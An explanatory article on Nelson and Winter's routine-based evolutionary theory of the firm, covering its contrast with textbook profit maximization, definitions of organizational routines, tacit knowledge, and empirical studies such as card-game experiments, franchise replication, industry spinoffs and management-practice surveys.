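# The routine-based evolutionary theory of the firm and what it has explained

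## Firms as carriers of routines: the theory and what it opposed

The routine-based evolutionary theory of the firm is an economic account of how firms behave and how industries change. Its central claim is that a firm mostly does what it has learned to do. Its production methods, pricing rules and ways of ordering stock are organizational routines, meaning repeated, recognizable patterns of action that several people in the firm carry out together. Routines persist, but firms sometimes improve them or copy them from each other. Firms with more profitable routines tend to grow at the expense of the rest. The American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out the theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which has influenced the study of management and technology more than economics itself.

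Nelson and Winter argued against the theory of the firm in economics textbooks. What they added is hard to understand without knowing how that theory works.

### The textbook firm

In static theory, as one may call the textbook account, firms maximize profit over known options and economists study markets in equilibrium. The starting point is a production function, a formula that gives the largest output a firm can get from any combination of inputs. Write output as f(L, K), where L is the number of workers and K the number of machines. If the product sells at price p, a worker costs w and a machine costs r, then the firm's profit is

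p × f(L, K) − wL − rK

and the firm picks the L and K that make this as large as possible. It hires until one more worker would add exactly w to its revenue, and it treats machines the same way. Equilibrium is the state in which every firm has made its best choice at the going prices and those prices balance supply against demand, so that nobody has a reason to change anything.

Suppose a factory must produce 100 crates of bottles a day and can use either of two techniques. Technique A takes ten workers and two machines, technique B takes six workers and four machines, and a machine costs $150 a day. At a daily wage of $60, A costs $900 and B costs $960, so the factory uses A. At a wage of $100, A costs $1,300 and B costs $1,200. The factory switches to B once the wage passes $75. When labor becomes more expensive, then, firms use less of it per crate. This is broadly what happens in the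 world, and static theory predicts it with almost no information about the firm, without considering who runs the factory or how they make decisions.

But the example took techniques A and B as given. The calculation doesn't explain who invented B, or when somebody might come up with a technique C that needs only five workers. It also has every firm with the same options and prices making the same choice. If a second factory across the road needs fourteen workers and two machines for its 100 crates, static theory has no ready explanation. An economist can always give the second factory a worse production function, but that assumes the difference between the factories instead of explaining it.

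In Nelson and Winter's theory, firms seek profit but do not find the best possible way of getting it. Looking back on the project in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) argued that the deepest problem with the textbook theory is its assumption that firms choose from a given list of options. A real firm has to discover, invent or stumble on most of those options before it can choose among them.

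### Routines, search and selection

The alternative has three steps, and the first is that firms act on routines. Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, distinguished three kinds in the formal models. Standard operating procedures, which include production techniques, determine how and how much a firm produces with its existing plant. An investment rule ties the growth or decline of that plant to the firm's profit. The third kind guides the firm's search for better ways of doing things. Scholars have since given "routine" several competing definitions. Routines can be flexible. Nelson (2017), in *Economics from an Evolutionary Perspective*, pointed out that firms in a fairly stable setting can learn to offer more when demand rises and less when it falls, without working out an optimum.

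The second step is search, a firm's attempt to find a better routine or technique by local innovation or by imitation. Firms search only when results fall below an acceptable level, behavior the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Acceptable results have to be good enough for the firm to survive and for the people in charge to settle for, but Nelson stressed that they may fall far short of what those people could achieve if they knew better. In a large company, dissatisfaction usually moves up the hierarchy. Winter described layers of control, each of which either fixes a problem from the layer below or passes it on, with the search widening as nearby remedies fail.

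Satisficing can sometimes fairly be described as maximizing with a search cost added, where the firm stops looking when further searching would cost more than it is likely to bring in. But to work out that stopping point, the firm would need to know the odds of finding options it has not yet thought of, and what they would be worth, which it does not know. Winter argued that when people must first discover their alternatives, or face too many to examine, limited resources force them to satisfice in some way. The search also does not need a definite end, because "look further" can remain an option until the moment of decision.

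The next part of the theory is market selection, in which firms with more profitable routines grow at the expense of the others. In the crate example, if the wage is $100 and 100 crates sell for $1,250, a factory using technique B makes $50 a day and one using A loses $50. The factory using B buys more machines. The one using A shrinks, or its losses push it below what its managers will accept and it searches for alternatives, perhaps copying B. Either way, the industry comes to use less labor per crate.

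Static theory made the same prediction. This didn't much bother Nelson, who wrote that evolutionary economists accept a good portion of the causal arguments in price theory textbooks but reject the assumptions underneath them. Winter was more worried about how such predictions were counted as evidence. He compared them to an economist's offer to walk down the street with you and let you keep any hundred-dollar bill you see. The economist will win that bet, but so would anyone with a different theory of why the bills are gone. Economists cannot use such successes to choose between the theories, and in practice they credit them to the theory they already hold.

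The two theories differ on how firms adjust. Under static theory, both factories use B once the wage has passed $75 and they have had time to install the machines. Under the evolutionary theory, A and B may coexist for years, the factory using A may never find B, and a firm's search may turn up C instead.

The formal models run these steps in sequence each period. Each firm starts with a stock of capital and a set of routines, which determine its output. The market sets a price. Price and costs determine each firm's profit, and the investment rule turns profit into expansion or contraction. The firm may then find a new technique through search, which is partly random, and may or may not adopt it. The next period starts with the resulting capital stocks and routines. This is a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next period depend only on the present state. The modeler does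 not have to assume that the industry is in equilibrium or that a firm has compared every existing technique.

### How far the biology goes

The theory has a clear parallel with Darwinian evolution. Routines provide inheritance by carrying a firm's way of doing things from one year to the next, as genes carry traits across generations. Search provides variation, and competition for profit provides selection.

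Nelson did not want to start from biology, however, and in 1995 he proposed a broader definition. He called a theory evolutionary if it explains how something changes over time through partly random variation, systematic selection among the variants, and some inertia that preserves what survives. This definition excludes the standard theory of economic growth, which treats growth as a moving equilibrium. It also excludes models in which firms grow or shrink purely by luck, because they lack systematic selection.

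The theory departs from biology in several ways, which Nelson and Winter acknowledged. People search with a purpose and look where they expect to find something, whereas mutations are blind. Engineers reject most designs on paper before anyone builds them. A firm can also change its routines during its own lifetime and pass the changes on to others. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and long ago rejected it as an account of heredity, but Nelson and Winter openly combined it with the Darwinian view. Firms also have no natural lifespan or size, so, as Nelson noted, counting the firms that use a routine is a poor guide to how common it is, and one has to weight them by size.

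According to Nelson, most empirical studies of change in an industry find that better practices spread mainly by imitation, as existing firms adopt them. The growth of good firms and the death of bad ones usually play a smaller part. An industry could therefore improve a great deal while hardly any of its firms shrank or closed, so improvement alone is not evidence that the market selected strongly among firms. In some sectors, profit is also the wrong measure. Nelson gave medical care and defense as examples, where professional judgment and politics do much to determine what survives.

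### Where the theory came from

Nelson and Winter were colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a California think tank funded largely by the US Air Force, from 1959 to 1961 and again in the later 1960s. Recalling this history nearly half a century later, Winter described a meeting of separate lines of work in which luck played a large part.

Milton Friedman had argued that competition works like natural selection, making firms behave as if they maximized profit, whatever goes on inside them. Winter doubted this, and in a Yale dissertation begun in 1959 and finished in 1964, he found that the conclusion depended on assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

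Nelson worked on growth and invention. By the late 1950s economists knew that capital accumulation could not account for the long-run rise in income per person, and they credited much of the remainder to technical change. Yet the growth theorists of the next decade mostly studied the properties of steady growth paths and left technical change unexplained. People who looked at it closely found an untidy process, as in a case Nelson later borrowed from Walter Vincenti, a historian of engineering. Around 1930 aircraft designers knew that the usual way of fixing wheels to a plane no longer suited the speeds planes had reached. They had several remedies in mind, disagreed about which to back, and learned only by trying them that retractable wheels were best. A theory that assumes everyone already knows the options cannot account for this kind of learning.

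The theory's picture of the firm came from the Carnegie School, a group around Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They watched companies make decisions and found that the companies set prices, outputs and input mixes through standard operating procedures and local problem-solving, not by optimizing. But they did not extend this account to markets. Winter had models of whole industries, but he had chosen the firms' rules mainly because they were easy to analyze. Reviewing Cyert and March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* in 1964, he saw that their account of firms and his models of industries each supplied what the other lacked.

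The ideas of Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist who put innovation at the center of capitalism, entered the theory partly by accident. In the autumn of 1967 Burton Klein, the head of RAND's economics department, came to borrow Winter's copy of *The Theory of Economic Development*, and Winter ended up agreeing to lecture on Schumpeter to Klein's undergraduates at Caltech. Rereading the book for the lecture, Winter found a way to treat what firms know how to produce as the temporary result of a historical process. The lecture grew into a RAND paper in 1968, and from 1969 he and Nelson tried to turn the paper into a journal article. Winter reports that this project failed but eventually led, thirteen years later, to their book.

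### What would count as success

The least demanding of three tests for a theory like this is whether it reproduces known facts. A theory that fails has a serious problem, but passing is weak evidence, since the modeler knows the facts in advance and can adjust the model until it fits. The evolutionary growth models pass this test. Nelson reported that they generate rising output per worker, capital per worker and real wages, along with a fairly steady return on capital. He readily admitted that standard growth theory generates all of these too.

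A harder test for a theory is whether it explains facts that a rival cannot. For this test, Nelson pointed to the large and lasting differences in productivity and profit between firms in the same industry, and to the slow spread of plainly superior technologies. Evolutionary economists expect both, while standard theory can accommodate them only with some difficulty.

The hardest test of a model is whether it predicts facts that played no part in building it, because tuning cannot help there. Nelson thought evolutionary predictions were unlikely to be systematically better or worse than orthodox ones, since accuracy depends so much on the details of the equations. He proposed asking instead whether an explanation seems right to people who know the field in detail. This has some value, because a model can fit the data for the wrong reasons and a specialist may notice. But specialists often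 formed their judgment on the same cases that inspired the theory, so their approval cannot replace a successful prediction.

The evolutionary theory has two rivals, static theory and dynamic optimizing theory. In the dynamic theory, firms enter, innovate, grow and exit over time while maximizing expected profit. Nelson and Winter's 2002 survey, *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics*, cites a well-known example by Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes. If the two factories were both perfect maximizers and paid for research with uncertain results, one might get lucky and then need ten workers where the other needs fourteen. That gap could last for years without any routines or satisficing. Unequal factories are therefore a problem for static theory, but they do not help decide between the evolutionary theory and the dynamic one. That would take more specific evidence, such as firms that stop looking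 for improvements once they are content, even when further search would be profitable.

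## What counts as an organizational routine

Looking for evidence of that kind requires recognizing a routine, which is not easy because Nelson and Winter used the word very flexibly, as they acknowledged in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. It could refer to a repeated pattern of activity in a whole organization, to one person's skill, or, as an adjective, to the smooth running of either. The three kinds of routine in their theory also differ widely. An operating procedure is something a crew does all day, while an investment rule may be one line in a budget. The third kind, procedures for changing other routines, includes a company's practice of appointing a committee whenever something goes wrong and its engineers' inclination to look for another step to mechanize.

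Nelson and Winter counted a firm's way of innovating as a routine because a firm may go about its research in much the same way year after year, even though it cannot predict what the research will turn up. They conceded that the concept fits research laboratories and consulting firms poorly. It fits best where an organization provides visibly the same thing over a long period, such as hand tools or lessons for second graders.

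### Tacit knowledge

Nelson and Winter modeled the routine on individual skill, by which they meant the ability to perform a smooth sequence of coordinated actions that usually works in its normal setting. A skilled person performs the steps automatically and makes many small choices without noticing them. A good typist types "through" without thinking but has to slow down for "hguorht."

Much of the knowledge behind a skill is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, gave the example of swimmers. They stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs and by filling them more than usual, and most do not know they do this.

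Tacitness is a matter of degree. Words are more useful for teaching algebra than carpentry, and more useful for carpentry than gymnastics. People can put a lot into words when enough is at stake. In emergencies, instructors have talked untrained people through landing a small plane by radio. Large operations are also hard to describe because nobody can grasp the whole and all the details at once, though many people can divide the details among themselves. A firm therefore cannot acquire another firm's routine just by reading a description, however good.

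### Memory, truce and target

Nelson and Winter argued that a firm preserves its working knowledge mainly by using it. In a plant that runs the same way every day, each worker needs to know only one job and the signals that call for it. A crane operator, for example, has to recognize the hand signal for "down a little more," or the signaler's skill is useless. Files and manuals help, but once the routine is running, people may need the blueprints only to find out what has gone wrong. Knowledge that nobody uses decays, so a firm can manage an extremely complicated operation every day and still struggle with something that comes up every other year.

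Levitt and March (1988) observed that routines give people the lessons of history without the history itself. People can therefore keep following a routine after its purpose has been forgotten, as in an anecdote that Hodgson (2004) retold from the historian Elting Morison in *The Concept of a Routine*. An efficiency expert watching film of motorized artillery crews in the Second World War could not explain why they paused for three seconds before firing. An old soldier recognized the pause as a holdover from the time when horses pulled the guns and somebody had to hold the horses.

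Nelson and Winter also see a routine as a truce between people whose interests conflict, because knowing how to do a job does not make someone willing to do it. Workers put in the usual effort, supervisors hand out the usual reprimands, and executives stop trying to unseat each other. Nobody has spelled out the terms, so people judge a new proposal partly by whether it looks like an attack on their position, and a change that would plainly help the firm may fail for that reason. Inertia therefore has two sources. People may not know how to work differently, which training can help with, or they may expect to lose by the change, which requires a different remedy.

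The terms of the truce often differ from the official rules. A company's official hours may be nine to five, but little useful work happens before 9:30 or after 4:45. The official hours are part of what Winter calls the nominal routine, the procedure as prescribed. Colleagues plan around the actual hours, so a few people who suddenly obeyed the rules could disrupt everyone else.

A working routine is also a target that managers try to maintain or reproduce. This takes effort because machines wear out, materials vary and people leave. If the only person who knows how to do a job quits, the successor has to reconstruct it from whatever clues remain and from the advice of colleagues, who may redefine the job in their own favor. Nelson and Winter describe the resulting change in the routine as a mutation.

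A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template. It can send over some experienced people, let newcomers watch the old crew, and check the original when something fails. A rival that wants to imitate the plant has no such access and must fill the gaps by guessing or by hiring away the firm's employees. Even the right equipment may not be enough. In Hungary, Polanyi watched a new imported machine for blowing light bulbs fail for a year to make a single flawless bulb, while its exact counterpart ran successfully in Germany.

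### What a routine is not

Hodgson reported a consensus that habits belong to individuals and routines to groups, which is narrower than Nelson and Winter's 1982 usage. In this sense, an office of typists has a routine when one person's action reliably triggers the next person's, not merely because they all type fast.

A technique is a way of turning inputs into output, as in the earlier example of six workers and four machines making 100 crates of bottles. The Hungarian factory had the German machine but not the routine that made it work. A capability is something a firm can do, such as deliver 100 crates a day, and different routines may provide the same capability. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (Becker, Lazaric, Nelson and Winter, 2005) described routines as the repositories of capabilities.

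A dynamic capability is a firm's ability to realign its resources as conditions change. The management scholars David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen developed the idea in the 1990s, and it overlaps with Nelson and Winter's procedures for changing other routines. But a firm can also change because a gifted owner makes one good decision, which need not be repeatable.

Scholars disagree more seriously about whether a routine is something people do or something they are able to do. Hodgson complained that Nelson and Winter used the word for both, much like confusing a computer program with its output. If a routine were behavior, he argued, every routine in a nine-to-five firm would vanish at five and reappear the next morning. He instead defined a routine as a disposition, the capacity of an organized group to go through a sequence of conditional responses to cues. This definition allows routines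 to persist when nobody is working, but researchers can only infer a disposition from behavior.

*Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) defines a routine roughly as a repeated, recognizable pattern of action. It distinguishes the ostensive aspect of a routine, which is the general pattern as participants understand it, from the performative aspect, which is what particular people do on a particular occasion. For example, everyone in a company may have roughly the same idea of how it hires people, although no two hirings go quite alike. People use the general idea to guide and justify their actions. Their actions in turn maintain the idea, or change it if enough people depart from it in the same way.

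Pentland and Feldman (2005) warned against mistaking the ostensive aspect for the written rules. In their example, a car dealership has a poster declaring that the customer is always right, and a mechanic laughs it off as something management put up. The poster is an artifact, while the ostensive aspect is the mechanic's understanding of how the shop treats customers. Matsubayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Developments of the Ostensive Aspect in Routine Dynamics*, traced how the meaning of the ostensive aspect shifted from paper to paper until Feldman (2016) largely replaced the concept with "patterning," the process by which actions form patterns.

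This research matters to the evolutionary theory because it questions how far routines stay the same. In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) studied how a university ran its student housing. Feldman set out to learn what kept routines fixed but found that they kept changing. Staff repaired what had gone wrong, pursued new possibilities that their work had opened, and tried to improve on results that were already acceptable. That last kind of change fits badly with satisficing. Still, a study of one university's housing cannot establish how fast routines usually change. Market selection only requires routines to be stable enough for a firm's advantage to last while the firm grows, so a routine that drifts over twenty years is stable enough.

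### Replicators and interactors

If routines are like genes, something must correspond to the organism. In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) used two terms from the philosophy of biology to argue that routines are replicators and the firm is their interactor. A replicator, such as a gene, is something that gets copied. The original must help cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original in relevant respects, the information that makes them similar must come from the original, and one thing must become two or more. An interactor, such as an animal, is a cohesive whole whose interactions with its environment cause some replicators to spread more than others.

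To make "cohesive whole" more exact, they wrote p(i, j) for the probability that i perishes if j does, and ε for a small positive number. A firm w then has to meet four conditions:

- For each of its routines r, p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε. If the firm dies, its routines almost certainly die too.
- Each routine is part of the firm and deals with the outside world through it.
- For any replicator or interactor x that is not one of those routines, p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε. The firm and outside things can survive without each other.
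- The firm's properties determine how many successors its routines can be expected to have in a given environment.

Employees' habits, as parts of the firm, fail the first condition because people keep their habits when the firm closes. A production team usually fails the third condition as an interactor in its own right, because it breaks up when its firm does. Mergers are harder to classify, since the legal firm disappears while some of its teams may carry on. Hodgson and Knudsen chose not to count a merger as a death, though they noted that routines seldom survive a merger intact.

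The first condition is the weak point. It is plausible for one firm's own copy of a routine but not for the routine as a type, which twenty other firms may also use. The theory is about how common each type becomes. If good practices spread mainly by imitation, as Nelson reported, a routine can keep spreading after the firm that invented it has gone bankrupt. Hodgson and Knudsen allow for this by counting copies in other firms as successors, but the firm's survival or failure is then weaker evidence of how the routine will fare.

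### Four hard cases

A manual that nobody follows is not a routine under any of these definitions. Feldman and Pentland treat it as an artifact, and Hodgson explicitly separates routines from official procedures. Levitt and March define routines more broadly, including forms, rules and procedures, but only those through which an organization operates. This matters mainly for evidence, because a researcher who compared manuals might conclude that two firms had inherited the same routine when their employees worked in quite different ways. A similar caution applies to AI developers' written specifications of how their models should behave.

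When a chain opens a fast-food outlet from a template, the crew's work meets every definition of a routine once it is under way. The evening before opening, a trained crew already has a routine in Hodgson's sense but has not yet performed one there. For Nelson and Winter, the template is a working restaurant whose staff can come and show the new crew what to do. If the chain sends only a binder, the new outlet is closer to an imitator working from clues. This case matters because the theory relies on profitable firms growing by copying what they already do.

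A franchisee is legally a separate firm, but it fails Hodgson and Knudsen's third condition for an interactor if its outlet would close when the chain collapsed. Counting legal firms would then misrepresent what the market is selecting.

Suppose software sets every price at unit cost plus 20 percent. Hodgson used this markup to show that a routine can be stable while its results are not, because prices change whenever costs do. The markup rule would qualify as a routine in the formal models. But a program running alone does not meet Hodgson's definition, which requires a group of people, or Feldman and Pentland's, which requires several actors whose actions depend on each other. Both definitions would include the wider practice in which accountants supply the costs and sales staff ask for exceptions.

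Tacit knowledge cannot explain why the markup rule persists, because anyone with access can copy the rule exactly or take a minute to change the markup from 20 to 25 percent. If the rule survives for ten years, perhaps managers are satisfied with the profits or have a truce with the sales department.

The last case is a team that improvises well every time. Nelson and Winter thought organizations were poor at improvising coordinated responses, because this takes more central control than organizations have. But they also counted regular ways of solving problems as routines. If the same person always takes charge and the team always divides up the work the same way, it has a routine for improvising. Feldman and Pentland could recognize a pattern in its varied performances, and Hodgson could include it too if the members respond to each other's cues in some regular way. If the team succeeds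 only because its members are brilliant, it has a capability without a routine, and Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss would say the individuals deserve more attention.

A researcher could get some evidence of whether a way of working is a routine by replacing one member and seeing whether the group still works that way. Without some check like this, any lasting success can count as a routine, and the claim that firms act on routines can't be disproved.

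### Working crews and fixed numbers

Nelson and Winter use "routine" differently in their prose and in their formal models, and this ambiguity has the largest consequences. In the prose, a routine is the coordinated behavior of people with tacit knowledge and conflicting interests. In the models, it is a technique, such as using 0.06 workers and 0.04 machines per crate, or a fixed number, such as the share of sales that a firm spends on research. A firm in the models copies a routine by adopting the numbers, whereas a firm as described in the prose has to train people, get them to respond to each other and settle a new truce.

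Nelson and Winter's models assume that a firm can expand by replicating its routine faultlessly and contract by running the same routine on a smaller scale. The models also let a firm imitate another's routine perfectly, an assumption Nelson and Winter called even more suspect. They defended these simplifications by arguing that weaker assumptions would complicate the analysis more than they would change its substance.

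That is plausible when copying errors are small compared with the differences between firms, but the crate factories show how easily it can fail. With wages at $100 a day, the firm using technique B earns $50 a day and builds a second plant, which in the model also earns $50. But if the new crew never coordinates quite as well and needs seven workers instead of six, the extra wage turns that profit into a loss of $50 a day. A plant using technique A loses the same amount, so the new plant has none of the advantage that was supposed to make B spread.

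The simplification also limits what a successful simulation can show. The model would run the same way whether its numbers stayed fixed because of a truce, tacit knowledge or an owner's stubbornness, so a good fit to the data does not support any one of these explanations over the others. It is therefore fair to ask whether the theory needs routines at all, as Foss (2006) did in the title *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* The formal models need firms that differ, keep their differences for a while and can copy each other. Whether routines make real firms behave this way depends on how accurately people copy them and how long they last.

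## Measuring routines and tracing how they are copied

Routines can play the role of genes in the theory only if they last, differ between firms and can be copied with some accuracy. They must also affect costs or earnings, because otherwise differences between them could not help one firm outgrow another.

Accuracy is a matter of degree, and animal breeders have a simple formula for what it is worth. Let S be the amount by which the parents chosen for breeding exceed the average of their generation in some trait, and let h² (the heritability) be the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. The offspring then exceed the old average by

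R = h² × S

Suppose the bottle makers who open new plants spoil 10 fewer crates per thousand than the average maker. With an h² of 1, their new plants also spoil 10 fewer. With an h² of 0.3, they spoil 3 fewer, and with an h² of zero, they are no better than average, however fast the good firms expand.

The ideal evidence would therefore be measurements of the same routine in parents and offspring, but researchers have rarely had this. They have mostly studied the four conditions separately, using whatever stand-in for a routine they could get.

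### Two players and six cards

A firm's routines are usually old and involve many people by the time a researcher arrives. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, avoided this problem by using a card game in which they could watch a routine form between two people.

The game uses six cards, the two, three and four of hearts and the two, three and four of clubs. Each player holds one card, hidden from their partner. The other four lie on the board, two face down and two face up, with one of the face-up cards in a target position. The pair has to get the two of hearts into that position. On each turn, a player exchanges their card for one on the board or passes. One player, the Colorkeeper, may exchange with the target only if the new card has the same suit as the old one, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if it has the same number. The two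 share their pay, which is higher if they finish quickly and in few moves.

Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who all played the same deals. In one deal, the three of clubs was in the target position, and the Colorkeeper already held the two of hearts but could not play it because the suits differed. In several pairs, the Colorkeeper passed while the Numberkeeper found the three of hearts and put it on the three of clubs, after which the Colorkeeper could finish. That took five moves, counting the passes. Other pairs needed six. Their Colorkeeper laid the two of hearts face up, took the two of clubs and put it on the target, and the Numberkeeper then picked up the two of hearts and finished. Either way works, but partners following different plans can easily get in each other's way, and one pair made twenty moves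 on the same deal.

Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs that a pair had formed a routine: the pair played more reliably, played faster, repeated the same sequences of moves, and sometimes used a familiar sequence when a better one was available. The last sign is the most informative because players who simply understood the game better would also speed up, but would have less reason to keep making the same avoidable mistake.

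The paper's title makes a more specific claim, that routines are stored as procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things, such as riding a bicycle, rather than for facts and events. Psychologists had found that procedural memory fades slowly, is hard to put into words and transfers poorly to a changed task. So after the pairs had practiced, the experimenters switched the players' roles and made the two of clubs the card to aim for. This was the same game with the suits reversed, and a player who understood its logic could have adapted quickly. But play slowed down, as one would expect if the players had acquired a skill. Winter found the evidence compelling, and valued the experiment for connecting the practiced skill of individuals to the capability of a group, though a group of only two. However, people who understand a game well also hesitate when they have to keep reminding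 themselves that the rules have changed. The slowdown is therefore better evidence that the pairs had settled into a pattern than that the pattern was stored in procedural memory.

What exactly the players stored is also open to question. The cards can be dealt in hundreds of ways, far too many for anyone to memorize a sequence for each. Egidi argued that players instead remember a few personal if-then rules, such as showing a card when the partner needs it, and recreate the sequence each time. On this account, the lasting part of a routine is the two players' separate sets of rules, which happen to fit together. A researcher who counted only repeated sequences would underestimate how much had persisted, because the same rules lead to different moves on different deals.

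Wollersheim and Heimeriks, in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, extended the game to study how people change a routine. Their 168 participants first played in pairs. After the usual switch of roles and target, the experimenters combined the pairs into 42 groups of four, putting those that had earned more since the switch together and those that had earned less together. The groups of high earners then coordinated more and more efficiently and acted more deliberately than the others, which suggests that adjusting a routine takes some thought as well as habit. However, skilled players could have produced much the same result, and Wollersheim and Heimeriks acknowledged that their measure could not directly distinguish pairs that had adapted well from pairs that had been good all along.

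In these games, each practice session lasts about 40 minutes and nobody quits. Partners share their pay, so they have no conflict for a truce to settle. A routine in a firm has to last for years among people who come and go and who want different things, so only studies of firms can show that routines persist there.

### Copying from a template

Companies that run many similar outlets are a natural place to study copying. Winter and Szulanski (2001), in *Replication as Strategy*, found companies using this "McDonalds approach" in more than 60 industries. Managers in such companies disagree about how closely an outlet should follow the template. Intel even used the same wall paint in all its chip plants. Other managers think the people running an outlet know their customers best and should adapt the template.

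Winter, Gabriel Szulanski, Dimo Ringov and Robert Jensen tested this in an American franchise chain that sold photocopying, office supplies and business services. They published the study as *Reproducing knowledge* (2012). *How to Replicate Success*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gave the main figures from a 2007 version. The sample was nearly 2,500 outlets that opened between 1991 and 2001, of which 111 closed in that period. Headquarters trained new owners to sell 12 standard products in set proportions, from 36 percent of revenue for the first to 2 percent for the twelfth. The researchers measured how far each outlet's revenue departed from this mix.

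An outlet was twice as likely to fail if it was one standard deviation away from the recommended mix, or if its share of revenue from products off the list was one standard deviation higher. These estimates account for the outlet's size, its past growth, changes of owner and nearby competitors. But fewer than 5 percent of the outlets closed, so most of those that departed from the template survived.

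This is not a clean measure of the harm done by copying errors, because an outlet's revenue mix depends on what its customers buy as well as on what its staff do. The researchers partly answered this objection by showing that outlets with an unusual mix also tended to sell products that were not on the list, which somebody must have decided to stock. However, an owner might have made that decision because the outlet was already in trouble. Controlling for past growth helps with this problem only if the trouble had already shown up in sales.

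The study also did not observe the routines. The magazine's explanation was that a new product may force an outlet to change how it hires and trains people, and that an owner who does not know which activities create the value may damage one of them by accident. This is plausible, and to be expected where much of the knowledge is tacit, but data on the outlets' revenue mix cannot confirm it. The researchers had no cost data either, so they could not say whether the most faithful outlets were also the most profitable.

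Outlets may depart from a template because an owner misjudges the local market or because routines drift without anyone noticing. *The Exploration Phase of Replication Strategies* adds that departures can be a side effect of outlets trying to pass on knowledge. If outlets learn from each other as well as from headquarters, a researcher who compares each outlet only with the official template will count some successful copying as error.

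Szulanski had earlier asked why practices spread so badly even inside one company. For *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), he collected 271 completed questionnaires from people involved in 122 attempts to transfer a best practice within eight companies. He found three main obstacles: the receiving unit often lacked the background to absorb the practice, nobody was sure why the practice worked, or the two units had a difficult relationship. These mattered more than motivation, the usual explanation, in which one unit hoards what it knows and the other resents being told.

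Szulanski's results point to missing knowledge more than conflicting interests, the two sources of inertia that Nelson and Winter identified. The results may overstate this difference, because managers answering a questionnaire will more readily report that a practice was hard to understand than that their department tried to make it fail.

### Firms descended from other firms

Employees who leave to start a competitor take some of what they know with them. If routines are heritable, the new firm should resemble the old one.

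Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon, spent years reconstructing such family trees. In *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (2007), he traced the backgrounds of the 725 firms that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966. He classed 145 of them as spinoffs, firms whose founders had worked for another carmaker. Hudson, for example, was started by a group that included Roy Chapin, who had worked at Olds. Spinoffs survived longer than most other entrants, and those from the leading firms did best. Many of the leading firms were in Detroit, but newcomers to the city that were not spinoffs did no better than similar firms elsewhere, which suggests that the advantage did not come from Detroit's suppliers and skilled workers. Klepper and his coauthors found that parentage also mattered in the tire and laser industries.

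Klepper took the success of companies started by former Olds employees as evidence that spinoffs inherit capabilities from their parents. Another explanation is that good firms hire good people. If Olds had hired the ablest engineers and managers in the country, they would have started better companies than other people did even if they had learned nothing useful at Olds.

Biologists have a similar problem when chicks resemble their parents, since the cause may be genes or the nest the chicks grew up in. One way to find out is to move eggs between nests. Researchers can't assign future founders to employers at random, but they can look beyond success for particular peculiarities that a founder's firm shares with the founder's old employer. General ability might explain why the firm survives, but it does not explain why the two firms share a peculiarity.

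Klepper and Sally Sleeper found in *Entry by Spinoffs* (2005) that spinoffs in the laser industry tended to start with types of laser that their parent firms had made. This does show inheritance, since ability alone would not lead a founder to one type of laser. But the founders may have inherited knowledge of a product and its buyers rather than routines, since two firms can make the same laser and organize the work quite differently.

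Damon Phillips came closer to tracing routines by studying law firms in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. In *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (2002), he found that when a lawyer left to found a firm, the more the founder could bring along, the better the new firm's chances of survival and the worse the parent firm's. The harm to the parent fits poorly with the comparison between routines and genes, because a parent that passes on a copy of a routine still has the original. If the departure hurts the parent, something has probably moved instead of being copied, such as clients or the lawyer's own skill.

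Phillips's later study, *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality* (2005), is more persuasive. Founders were more likely to promote women in their new firms if their old firms had a history of women in leading positions, and less likely if women there had mostly held subordinate jobs. Legal talent seems unlikely to explain this pattern. Self-selection might, because lawyers comfortable working under women may have preferred firms where women were in charge. One could check this by comparing founders who joined the same firm in the same years but left before and after its practice changed.

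Even a clear result would not settle what was carried from the old firm to the new one. A founder who leaves alone brings habits and memories of how the old office worked, but not the group whose members respond to each other's cues, which is what Hodgson means by a routine. The founder has to rebuild it with new people. A whole department that leaves together can take much more of the routine, so studies of descent should ideally record how many people left and whether they had worked as a team.

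### Whether practices change results

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen produced some of the best evidence on whether ways of working affect results, though they did not set out to test evolutionary theory. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), interviewers telephoned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the plant tracked its performance and what happened to people who did badly, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 without the managers' knowledge. The interviewers did not know how well the firm was doing.

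Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and less likely to go out of business. Scores also differed a great deal between firms in the same country and industry. To check that the differences were real, a second interviewer called a different manager at 64 of the firms, usually at another plant, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73. This supports the view that a way of working belongs to a firm and not just to the manager interviewed.

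The survey cannot show that the practices caused the profits, since a profitable firm may have more time and money for management. *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Bloom and four colleagues, addressed this problem with a randomized trial covering 28 plants that belonged to 17 cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all the plants in the experiment, then stayed four more months at a randomly chosen group to help introduce 38 practices. Many were basic, such as recording why a loom had stopped or keeping track of the yarn in the storeroom. Productivity at the plants that received the extra help rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with the others.

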